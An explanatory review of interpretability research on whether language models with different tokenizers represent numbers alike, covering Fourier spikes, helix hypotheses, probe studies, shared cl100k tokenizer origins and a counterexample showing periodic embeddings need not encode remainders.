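# Do language models with different tokenizers represent numbers in the same way?

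## How models split numbers into tokens, and what counts as a shared representation

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Models learn to add without anyone programming arithmetic into them, and several researchers who study how they do it have arrived at a similar picture. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They reported that all three represent a number by its size and by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for instance, 7, 17 and 27 sit at the same place, as 7 in the morning and 7 in the evening do on a clock face. They call the line for size and the circles together a helix, and argue that the models add by combining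 positions on it (the Clock algorithm).

If unrelated models represent numbers with the same circles, they may all have found the same good way to do arithmetic. The match may also arise because the models learned from similar text and many of them split numbers into tokens by similar rules. Other models split numbers quite differently, so including them in the comparison makes it possible to test the first explanation.

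### The parts of a model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens rather than as letters or numerical values. A tokenizer, a procedure that developers fix before training, cuts the text into these units. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token before any layer has processed it. The embedding of "37" starts out random, with no built-in relation to the embeddings of "36" and "38", so any order among the number embeddings comes from training.

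The model then keeps one vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. This vector, after a given layer, is the hidden state. Kantamneni and Tegmark write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and $m$ is the contribution of the feed-forward part of the layer (the MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each of the thousands of MLP neurons responds to a pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

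To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the number's last digit, from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the state, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use with activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state with the state from another prompt. For example, they might run the model on "30 + 20 =", store the hidden state at 30, then run "40 + 20 =" with the stored state in place of the one at 40. If the score for 50 rises sharply, the stored state carried the information about 30 that the model uses to compute the sum.

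### How tokenizers cut numbers

Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding or a similar method. Byte pair encoding starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Numbers get no special treatment, so a number has its own token if it was common enough in the sample. The resulting splits can be odd. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), a blog post about GPT-2's tokenizer, shows that it splits 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1. Every year from 1930 to 2020 has its own token, but 2021 does not.

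GPT-J and Pythia have a single token for every small number up to a certain point, and for only some of the numbers above it. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that this unbroken run ends at 361 for GPT-J and 557 for Pythia. The GPT-J figure counts numbers preceded by a space, which have different tokens from numbers without one. That probably explains why the blog post gives 521 for the GPT-2 tokenizer, which GPT-J also uses.

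Developers later removed the irregularity with two kinds of rule. A multi-digit tokenizer such as Llama 3's has a token for every number from 0 to 999 and cuts longer numbers into groups of three digits. A single-digit tokenizer makes every digit its own token. Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use single-digit tokenizers, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026). Google's Gemma 2 does too. The table leaves out spaces and marks each cut with a dot.

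| Model | Numbers with a token of their own | "347 + 231 =" | 216456 | First output for the answer 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 to 361 (with a leading space), then with gaps | 347 · + · 231 · = | irregular pieces | 578 if it has a token, otherwise a first piece |
| Pythia | 0 to 557, then with gaps | 347 · + · 231 · = | irregular pieces | 578 if it has a token, otherwise a first piece |
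| Llama 3 | 0 to 999 | 347 · + · 231 · = | 216 · 456 | 578 |
| Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Llama 1 and 2 | 0 to 9 | 3 · 4 · 7 · + · 2 · 3 · 1 · = | 2 · 1 · 6 · 4 · 5 · 6 | 5 |

The six-digit example for Llama 3 comes from *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), a sequel to the earlier post. Six digits divide evenly into threes, so the example doesn't show which end the grouping starts from. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that Llama 3 groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 · 000 · 0. The token 216 therefore stands for 216 thousand in 216456 but for 216 tens in 2164, which Llama 3 splits into 216 · 4. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1 · 234 · 567 and the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units.

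Models from the same developer can split numbers differently. Llama switched from single digits to groups of three between its second and third generations. The 2024 blog post lists DeepSeek among the single-digit models, but *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 represents all 1,000 short numbers as single tokens. Some recent tokenizers still split every digit, including one the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes, which was built from scratch for English, Japanese, Chinese and Korean.

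The right-hand column of the table matters at least as much as how the prompt is split into tokens. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out that Llama 3 must determine all three digits of 578 in a single pass through its layers. Gemma 2 needs only the 5 in its first pass and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later passes, when the digits already written are part of its input.

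*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, turns this into a general argument about training. A random guess is right one time in 1,000 among three-digit tokens and one time in 10 for a single digit, although guessing three digits in a row also succeeds one time in 1,000. The feedback differs, however. If a multi-digit model outputs 579 and only the 9 is wrong, it gets one error signal for the whole token and no credit for the 5 and the 7, while a single-digit model gets a separate signal for each digit. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 therefore learned different tasks, which matters when comparing them. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that 11 stated how their models tokenize numbers. Another 83 compared models across the two schemes without saying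 so.

### Finding periods in a table of embeddings

The evidence for circles usually begins with the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each. Write the embeddings of the numbers 0 to $N-1$ as the rows of a table, and call the row for the number $n$ $\mathbf{e}(n)$. Fu and colleagues compute

$$\mathbf{F}_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{e}(n)\, e^{-2\pi i \nu n}, \qquad \nu = \frac{k}{N}, \quad k = 0, \dots, N-1$$

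The frequency $\nu$ is in cycles per number, so a wave with $\nu = 1/10$ repeats every 10 numbers. The formula measures how well each column of the table matches a wave of frequency $\nu$, and the power $\|\mathbf{F}_\nu\|^2$ is the sum of the squared matches over all columns. A Fourier spike at period 10 means that the power at $\nu = 1/10$ stands out from the power at nearby frequencies.

For example, a table for 0 to 999 could have a single column whose entry for $n$ is $\cos(2\pi n/10)$. The entries fall from 1 at $n = 0$ to −1 at $n = 5$, and return to 1 at every multiple of 10. At $\nu = 1/10$ the thousand terms add up to 500, and dividing by $\sqrt{1000}$ and squaring gives a power of 250. The mirror frequency 9/10 has the same power, as it must for any table of real numbers, and every other frequency has zero power.

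If the column instead holds 1 for numbers that end in 7 and 0 for all others, it still repeats every 10 numbers, but its values change abruptly, so a single wave can't reproduce it. The power is 10 at each of the frequencies 0, 1/10, 2/10, up to 9/10. Leaving out the constant part and the mirror images, these frequencies correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The shorter periods are the harmonics of period 10.

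This partly explains why periods 2, 5 and 10 appear so often in this literature. A model could have one feature for even numbers and another for multiples of five, but it could also have only a sharp pattern in the last digit, which would still produce spikes at all three periods. The transform measures how strongly a table repeats but doesn't identify what repeats.

### What the hypothesis means when every digit is a token

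The transform needs one row per number, and Llama 3 provides 1,000 rows. GPT-J's unbroken run of single-token numbers ends at 361, but Kantamneni and Tegmark used only 0 to 360 because 360 has many divisors. They also took the hidden states after the first layer rather than the raw embeddings. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues chose only models with a token for each number from 0 to 999, and note that each such model has exactly one vector for the token 42.

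Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so it has only ten number embeddings and no single vector for a number like 42. Ten embeddings can't show whether a pattern repeats every 10 numbers, because there is no second cycle to compare with the first. In a Fourier transform with $N = 10$, the only frequencies are multiples of 1/10, so any variation among the ten vectors appears entirely at period 10 and its harmonics. The embeddings of a single-digit tokenizer therefore can neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis.

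If Gemma 2 has a helix for 37, its layers must build it from the separate tokens 3 and 7. Attention carries information only forward, so the hidden state at the 3 is the same whether the number turns out to be 3, 37 or 347. The helix is most likely to appear at the 7, the first position where both digits are available. The next token is another candidate, because only a plus sign or a space shows that the number has ended. For a single-digit tokenizer, the hypothesis is therefore that, after some layer, the hidden state at the last digit (or just after it) depends on the value of the whole number in the same way as Llama 3's hidden state at its single token 37. That means a line for size and circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100.

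The last digit of a number determines whether it is even and what remains after division by 5 or 10. If a tokenizer splits 37 into 3 and 7, a probe at the position of the 7 could recover all of this from that token alone. Detecting periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore provides almost no evidence that the model has combined the digits into one number. The evidence has to come mainly from period 100 and from size, which depend on both digits.

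Even if we can read a number's remainder after division by 100 from a model, the model might represent that remainder as a point on a circle of period 100, or it might store the two digits separately, such as the 3 and the 7 in 37. On the circle, 39 and 40 are neighbors, although they differ in both digits. Telling the two representations apart requires examining their geometry or intervening on the model.

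Multi-digit models also have to combine tokens to represent numbers above 999, and there is evidence that they do this at the last token, to some extent. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token of long numbers in Llama 3.2 1B and recovered the group of digits just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth group back. Because the probes read each group separately, the result fits a side-by-side record of the groups at least as well as it fits a single helix for the whole value.

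Fu and colleagues ran a related test on numbers up to 999,999, using probes to read remainders from the last token's hidden state in a middle layer. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. For the remainder after division by 1,000, the probes scored 98.1% on GPT-2 and 92.1% on Llama 3 8B. Llama's score is less impressive because the last token of a six-digit number such as 216 · 456 is already that remainder. For the remainder after division by 7, which depends on every digit, the probes scored at chance on nearly all the models. Neither team tested a model that gives each digit its own token.

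### Three kinds of agreement, and what would explain them

Claims that two models represent numbers in the same way vary widely in strength. The weakest is that the models have the same spectrum, meaning that the Fourier transforms of their number vectors have spikes at the same periods. Štefánik and colleagues found this kind of agreement among models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, where every pair had the same 63 strongest frequencies. All of these models have single tokens for 0 to 999, so the result doesn't show what happens under another tokenizer.

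A stricter standard for a shared representation is that, in both models, a linear probe can sort numbers by their remainder after division by, for example, 10. This property, separability, does not follow from a spike. Fu and colleagues trained a network with a larger spike at period 10 than a comparable Transformer (the standard design for language models), but linear probes on that network did no better than chance.

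In the most demanding sense, two models share a representation only if they use the same algorithm, meaning that they combine numbers by the same steps. Probes can't establish this, because several procedures can use the same representation. Small Transformers trained on clock arithmetic learn at least two different algorithms, which researchers have named the Clock and the Pizza. A rival account for full-size models is the bag of heuristics, in which many neurons with simple rules jointly favor the right answer and there is no ordered procedure to share. Deciding between such accounts requires interventions like activation patching, and ideally a map of the circuit, the subset of components that performs the computation.

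Three explanations compete for whatever agreement there is, and they come apart when the tokenizer changes.

If the circles are a shared solution to arithmetic, they should appear in any model that adds well, however it splits numbers into tokens. Gemma 2 should have them at the last digit or soon after, including the circle of period 100, and patching them should change its sums as it does in Llama 3. This view is compatible with Gemma 2 writing its answer one digit at a time and needing less of the sum at each step, but it would be much harder to defend if Gemma 2 had no circles for the numbers being added.

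The circles may come from the statistics of the text and have little to do with arithmetic. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in a training corpus, and the counts alone have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. If the text is the source, any system that learns from ordinary text and has a vector for each number should show the same spikes, whether or not it can add, and changing the text should change what it learns. Single-digit models read the same kind of text, so their hidden states might carry traces of the pattern too, but there would be no reason to expect patching those traces to change the model's answer to a sum.

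If the tokenizer affects how models represent numbers, the models should cluster by tokenization scheme. Llama 3 should resemble OLMo 2 more than it resembles its predecessor Llama 2, which should resemble Gemma 2. The periods should also depend on token length. In a long sum, a model with three-digit tokens produces each group of the answer as a remainder after division by 1,000, whereas a single-digit model only has to produce remainders after division by 10. A circle of period 100 would therefore be natural for Llama 3 but has no obvious use in Gemma 2.

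These explanations are compatible. The training text could account for the shared spectrum while the tokenizer determines which algorithm a model learns. Comparing off-the-shelf models can't fully separate the explanations, since Llama 3 and Gemma 2 differ in training text and architecture as well as in how they split numbers into tokens. A clean test requires training models that differ in only one of these respects.

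## Similarities in the number embeddings of different models

Comparisons of off-the-shelf models can still show how widely number representations agree. Embeddings are the easiest representations to compare because researchers can read them from a model's published files without running it.

### Spikes in eleven systems

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that the number embeddings of many Transformers have Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues then looked for the same spikes in a much wider range of systems.

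| Kind of system | Systems |
|---|---|
| Transformers | GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Other language models | Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM, Kimi-Linear |
| Word vectors | GloVe, FastText |

The models in the second row replace all or most of the usual attention with methods that need less computation to carry information along a text. GloVe and FastText are older and much simpler. Each is a list of word vectors computed from which words tend to occur near each other, and includes vectors for numbers written in digits.

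The spectra of all eleven models' number embeddings have peaks at the frequencies 1/10, 1/5 and 1/2. The embeddings differ in scale between models, so Fu and colleagues divided each spectrum by its median to make the peaks comparable.

The word vectors are the strongest evidence that the spikes don't show that a model has found a good way to do arithmetic. GloVe has the spikes even though it can't add, since it has no layers and produces no answers. FastText is slightly weaker evidence because, unlike GloVe, it can build a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. The vectors for 137 and 237 would then be similar simply because both numbers end in 37.

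In their summary of the work, Fu and colleagues attribute the shared spectrum to how numbers are distributed in text. The spikes in the raw number counts presumably arise because people write 50 and 100 more often than 51 and 103. Fu and colleagues compare the shared spectrum to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as octopuses, which evolved separately under similar pressures.

This is good evidence that text alone can produce the spikes, but it doesn't show that text alone can produce the full helix, because the three periods common to all eleven systems don't include 100, and spikes don't guarantee separability.

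### Comparing models in pairs

Štefánik and colleagues measured how similar the models are, which similar-looking spectra alone don't show. They compared eight models from three families: OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI), Llama 3 (Meta) and Phi 4 (Microsoft).

Two models' embeddings can't be compared entry by entry, because the vectors may have different lengths and training gives the individual entries no fixed meaning. Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem by comparing relations within each model. For every pair of numbers $m$ and $n$, it measures the similarity $s_A(m,n)$ of their embeddings in model A, and does the same in model B. With 1,000 numbers this gives two lists of 499,500 similarities, and the score is the correlation between the lists:

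$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B) = \operatorname{corr}_{m<n}\big(s_A(m,n),\ s_B(m,n)\big)$$

The score is high if the numbers that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

Models trained on similar text will have somewhat similar embeddings for any tokens, so a high score for numbers means little on its own. As a baseline, Štefánik and colleagues computed the same score for 1,000 random tokens that are in every model's vocabulary. Numbers scored higher than random tokens in every pair of models, both within and across families. Some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less closely.

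Two models could also get a high score without arranging numbers in circles. If both placed the numbers along a line, with 41 next to 42 and far from 900, their lists of similarities would match well. A random set of tokens has no such shared order. The baseline therefore shows that the models' embeddings don't match equally well for all tokens, but it doesn't show what structure the number embeddings have in common.

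The second measure compares frequencies directly. Štefánik and colleagues first reduced the embeddings to their main directions of variation with principal component analysis (PCA), then applied the Fourier transform and ranked the frequencies by strength. For each pair of models, they listed the $k$ strongest frequencies in each and divided the count of frequencies on both lists by the count on at least one, so identical lists score 1. At $k = 63$, every pair of models scored 1 on numbers, which means that the models shared the 63 frequencies mentioned earlier.

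They chose 63 by trying different values of $k$ and keeping the highest one at which all the models agreed perfectly, because they reasoned that the frequencies further down the ranking are mostly noise. The perfect score is therefore partly a product of the method, but the method doesn't explain why the models agree on as many as 63 frequencies. A table of 1,000 rows has about 500 distinct frequencies, and two random selections of 63 would have only about eight in common. A pattern that repeats every 100 numbers can have power at 50 of the 500, so the agreement probably extends well beyond periods 2, 5 and 10.

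The comparison ignores the order of the frequencies within the top 63, how strong each one is, and which directions in the embeddings carry it. When $k$ exceeds about 250, random tokens agree better across models than numbers do. Štefánik and colleagues note that for numbers most of the strength is in a few frequencies, while for random tokens it is spread far more evenly.

### Reading exact values from embeddings

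Embeddings could share these frequencies and still be too imprecise to distinguish 486 from 487. Earlier studies suggested such imprecision, because their linear probes recovered numbers with low accuracy. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, by Kadlčík and several members of the same team, attributes the low accuracy to the probes.

A probe for a number's last digit can learn from about 100 examples of each digit, but a probe for the exact value has only one vector per number. If the vector for 42 is in the training set, the probe can memorize it, so a correct answer isn't evidence of how the embeddings are organized. If 42 is left out, an ordinary classifier has no basis for choosing it, because no training example has that answer. A useful test must therefore check whether the probe can infer where 42 should be from the other numbers.

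The solution was to give the probe a formula for every number. For a number $n$, let $\mathbf{s}_n$ be a list of sine and cosine values calculated at $n$. Given an embedding $\mathbf{x}$, the probe scores each candidate $n$ as

$$\text{score}(n) = (W_{\text{out}}\,\mathbf{s}_n)^{T}(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x})$$

and picks the candidate with the highest score. $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding to 100 values, and $W_{\text{out}}$ converts the waves into the same 100-value format, so that the two can be compared. The probe learns both matrices. It doesn't learn $\mathbf{s}_n$, which exists for 42 whether or not 42 was in the training set. If the embeddings follow a regular wave pattern, matrices fitted to the other numbers will also put 42 in the right place.

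Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested the wave probe on each group after training it on others. It had to choose among all 1,000 numbers, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. They also ran it on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers, and checked that its accuracy fell to zero. For comparison, they built one probe that fits a straight line to the values, one that fits a logarithmic scale, and one that has the same structure as the wave probe but uses each number's binary digits instead of waves.

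The wave probe did better than all of these and was nearly perfect on almost every model. The binary version failed, which shows that the probe's structure alone doesn't produce the result. The embeddings are similar in that they vary with the number in regular waves.

That is a weaker claim than the helix hypothesis. The waves in $\mathbf{s}_n$ come from a general formula and aren't limited to periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the probe can mix them freely. Its success shows that the embeddings are precise and regular, but not that they consist of circles with those four periods.

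### Later layers and longer numbers

Štefánik and colleagues then examined whether the pattern persists inside the models. They built a stricter probe in which each feature has to follow a single sine wave. The probe learns only each wave's frequency, height and starting point, plus a projection from the hidden state. Instead of bare sums, they used numbers in about 700,000 passages of ordinary writing, from sources such as recipes, legal documents, math problems and medical codes. They again tested the probes on numbers not in the training set.

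Probes were more than 80% accurate on almost every layer of six models, and more than 90% accurate on most. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers, where the information about a number is spread over many more features and is harder to separate from everything else in the text. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the other middle layers too. Probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer, unless it was the first or last. Transfer between layers was weakest in OLMo 2 1B.

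These results are weaker evidence than a separate confirmation at every layer would be. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so what the early layers add tends to persist. Štefánik and colleagues found that this persistence is the main source of the consistency. In Llama 3.2 1B, the output of the attention step largely broke the wave pattern, and the feed-forward part of the layer then restored much of it.

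Probes trained on short arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary writing, while probes trained on ordinary writing worked on both. Many studies of how models add use only bare sums, so their detailed findings may not apply to a number in a news story.

The team tested longer numbers, of two to six tokens, using BBC articles published after the models' training data ended or after their release. Accuracy was 99% on the neighboring group of digits but dropped sharply beyond three tokens. The team repeated the test with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates a hidden state into the tokens the model seems likely to output. TunedLens recovered number tokens from at most two positions back, with only about 50% accuracy.

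Given the gap between 50% and 99% for the same hidden states, if a general tool failed to find whole numbers in the hidden states of a single-digit model, that would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent them.

### OLMo 2 32B and four repaired embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues found that the wave probe performed poorly on only one model, OLMo 2 32B. The main directions of its number embeddings show little of the regular wave shape visible in the other models. In its Fourier transform, the frequencies that are weak in the other models are much stronger, so any peaks stand out less. Kadlčík and colleagues also measured how often eight of the models made mistakes when adding numbers from 1 to 499 and subtracting numbers from 1 to 999, without giving them worked examples.

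| Model | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| **OLMo 2 32B** | **0.05%** | **0.37%** |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 1.42% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 0.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Phi 4 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

OLMo 2 32B lacks regular number embeddings but made fewer addition errors than every other model in the table except Phi 4, so a model can add well without them. OLMo 2 1B got more than a fifth of the additions wrong, even though its number embeddings are more or less regular.

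The exception, OLMo 2 32B, shows that sharing a tokenizer and training text does not guarantee the same embeddings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built the OLMo 2 models. The 32B model has the same tokenizer and mixture of training text as the 7B and 13B models, and its embedding vectors have the same number of dimensions as the 13B model's. It differs from the 13B model in having more layers (64 instead of 40), a more efficient form of attention, a lower peak learning rate and more training tokens (6.6 trillion instead of 5.6 trillion). Any of these differences could explain the exception, or it could be due to chance.

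OLMo 2 32B may still have a helix after its first few layers. Each number has its own vector, so even if these vectors are irregular, a layer can map them to a more orderly representation in the hidden state. Kantamneni and Tegmark found their helix after the first layer, not in the raw embeddings. Running the layer probes on OLMo 2 32B would check this, but Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits. Their description of sinusoidal representations as "almost perfectly universal" therefore doesn't cover this model, which much of the same team had reported as an exception four months earlier.

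Kadlčík and colleagues looked for a link between irregular embeddings and arithmetic mistakes within a model. On Llama 3 1B, the wave probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 could occur as an input in the addition test, where it appears in about 0.4% of the possible pairs. Misread numbers were involved in 4.6% of the addition errors, more than ten times their share. Subtraction shows no such excess. The numbers 4, 977 and 999 appear in about 0.6% of the possible pairs and 0.39% of the errors.

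They then tried to repair the four embeddings. They froze the probe and used gradient descent to adjust only these vectors to fit the pattern of the other numbers. On additions with one of the four numbers as an input or the answer, Llama's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. In multiplication, it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%.

Moving the vectors toward the pattern improved the model's answers, which is some evidence that the model uses it. The experiment was very small, as its authors acknowledge, and most of the errors remained. The error rate after the repair was 13.0%, still far above the model's 2.58% in the general addition test, so irregular embeddings can't be the only problem with these numbers.

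In the later study, Štefánik and colleagues similarly altered hidden states. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they blended in a vector that their probe would decode as the right one. At the best layer and strength, this corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. Because the vector already contained the answer, the experiment shows that later layers can use a number in this format, but not how the model would have calculated it.

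### A common source for three tokenizers

The agreement between Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 does not provide three independent results on the effect of the tokenizer, even though the models come from three different organizations.

All three families draw on cl100k, a vocabulary OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Walsh and colleagues state that OLMo 2 borrows both the vocabulary and its rule for splitting text before tokens are merged. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3's vocabulary combines 100,000 tokens from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer software, with 28,000 new ones for languages other than English. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) examined the tokenizer itself and confirmed that Llama 3's tokenizer uses GPT-3.5's list of 100,000 merges and adds 27,744 new ones.

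In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) describe Phi 4's tokenizer only as tiktoken with a vocabulary padded to 100,352 entries. The files on Microsoft's Phi-4 page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face show that this vocabulary is cl100k_base. An update there by piero2c, *Change tags*, includes a file named cl100k_base.tiktoken.

Tokenizers based on cl100k also inherit its rule for splitting numbers. *Peek2* (2026), a paper on faster tokenizer software, describes how cl100k's first step splits digits into groups of three. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared ten vocabularies by the share of tokens they have in common and found that those of GPT-3.5/4, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 formed a separate cluster.

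The two probe studies compared models that split numbers into tokens in the same way because their tokenizers come from the same source. This shared origin also affects the random-token baseline. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that a token must be fairly common to appear in several distinct tokenizers, but these tokenizers overlap mainly because they come from that same source.

The families differ in their training text. Abdin and colleagues report that synthetic data, much of it generated by other language models, made up the bulk of Phi 4's training data. More than 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining text came from the web. Their 63 strongest frequencies still match, so with the same tokenizer, the spectrum persists despite a large change in training text. Phi's weaker match in the similarity analysis could be due to its unusual training text, though the comparison can't show this.

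Fu and colleagues give better grounds for generalizing, because the models they study don't all use vocabularies derived from cl100k. Of the numbers from 0 to 999, GPT-2 has single tokens for 819, Mamba for 877 and Falcon-Mamba for 999. The spikes therefore don't depend on one company's vocabulary or on having a token for every number. But all these models have a single vector for most numbers below 1,000, which the method requires.

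None of the three studies includes a model that tokenizes each digit separately, such as Qwen. This gap is unavoidable for embeddings, because ten digit vectors are too few to show a repeating pattern. But researchers could train the same kind of layer probe on Qwen's hidden state at the last digit of numbers like 437, then test it on numbers left out of the probe's training.

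## Why periodic embeddings need not encode remainders

A Fourier spike at period 10 means that something in the embeddings repeats every 10 numbers. To add on a circle of period 10, a model would need to know that 37 ends in 7, but the spike doesn't guarantee that a trained linear probe can read this from the embedding of 37. Fu and colleagues proved that a probe can read a number's remainder only if the embeddings have some Fourier power at the matching period, but that it may do barely better than guessing no matter how much of that power they have.

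### Power and the distance between classes

The theorem covers the numbers 0 to $N-1$ and a period $T$ that divides $N$. Sort the numbers into $T$ classes by their remainder $r$ after division by $T$, so that for $T = 10$ the class $C_7$ holds 7, 17, 27 and so on. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$ be the mean embedding of class $C_r$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the mean of all the embeddings. Write $\mathbf{b}_r$ for the offset of a class mean from the overall mean, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_r - \boldsymbol{\mu}$, and $\mathbf{w}_n$ for the offset of the embedding of $n$ from the mean of its own class. Two matrices then describe how the embeddings spread:

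$$S_B = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{r} \mathbf{b}_r \mathbf{b}_r^{\top}, \qquad S_W = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} \mathbf{w}_n \mathbf{w}_n^{\top}$$

The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far apart the class means are, and the within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how far numbers are from the mean of their own class. The trace of each matrix, written $\operatorname{tr}$, is its total variance over all directions. A linear probe works well if, in some directions, the class means are far apart and the classes are narrow.

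The total harmonic power adds up the Fourier power at period $T$ and its harmonics:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \|\mathbf{F}_{\ell/T}\|^2$$

For $T = 10$ these are the frequencies 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 9/10. Fu and colleagues show that this power and the between-class scatter are the same quantity, up to a factor of $N$:

$$\operatorname{tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

A wave whose frequency is a multiple of 1/10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27. The transform at that frequency therefore depends only on the sum of each class, and differences between 7 and 17 do not affect it. Those differences appear at the remaining frequencies, whose power (leaving out frequency zero) adds up to $N \operatorname{tr}(S_W)$. As a check, the column of cosines from the introduction to the Fourier transform had a power of 250 at both 1/10 and 9/10. $\Phi_{10}$ is therefore 500, and 500/1000 is 0.5,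 the variance of the ten cosine values.

If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the class means coincide. The theorem's claim that no linear probe can then beat chance is true of trained probes, but not of every possible linear rule. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, yet the rule "negative means even" is right for four of the six. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on erasing concepts from models, shows that a linear probe trained with the standard classification loss can improve on a constant guess if and only if the class means differ. Researchers train their probes this way, so in practice the embeddings need some power at period $T$ for a probe to beat chance.

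The theorem also shows that high harmonic power doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can recover remainders. For any period $T$, any amount of harmonic power and any small margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there are embeddings with more than that amount of power from which no linear classifier can predict the remainder mod $T$ with accuracy above $1/T + \varepsilon$.

### A counterexample on a line

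The proof constructs embeddings with a single dimension. For $T = 10$ and the numbers 0 to 999, each number sits on a line at

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

The $A$ term depends on the last digit, and the $B$ term depends on the digits before it. With $A = 5$, the number 37 is at $35 + 3B$.

If $B = 0.03$, the digits before the last one hardly matter. All the numbers that end in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those that end in 8 start at 40. The numbers fall into ten separate bands on the line, so a linear classifier can identify the last digit of each one.

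If $B = 50$, each block of ten numbers lies entirely above the previous block, so the last digits run in order from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear classifier with ten classes gives each class a score that is linear in the position $e(n)$ and picks the class with the highest score. Which of ten straight lines is highest can change at most nine times as $e(n)$ increases, so the classifier can only divide the positions into at most ten intervals and assign one digit to each. Within an interval, every run of ten consecutive numbers contains exactly one with the assigned digit. Each of the nine cuts can add at most one more correct answer, so the classifier is right for at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers, or 10.9%. The argument works for any $B$ above 45, where the blocks no longer overlap.

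The $B$ term has the same average in all ten classes, so it has no effect on the between-class scatter or the harmonic power.

| | $B = 0.03$ | $B = 46$ | $B = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-class scatter | 206.25 | 206.25 | 206.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.75 | 1,763,157 | 2,083,125 |
| Total harmonic power $\Phi_{10}$ | 206,250 | 206,250 | 206,250 |
| Power at frequency 0.099 | 0.02 | 56,500 | 66,700 |
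| Power at frequency 0.100 | 65,500 | 65,500 | 65,500 |
| Power at frequency 0.101 | 0.02 | 54,300 | 64,200 |
| Best linear classifier | 100% | at most 10.9% | at most 10.9% |

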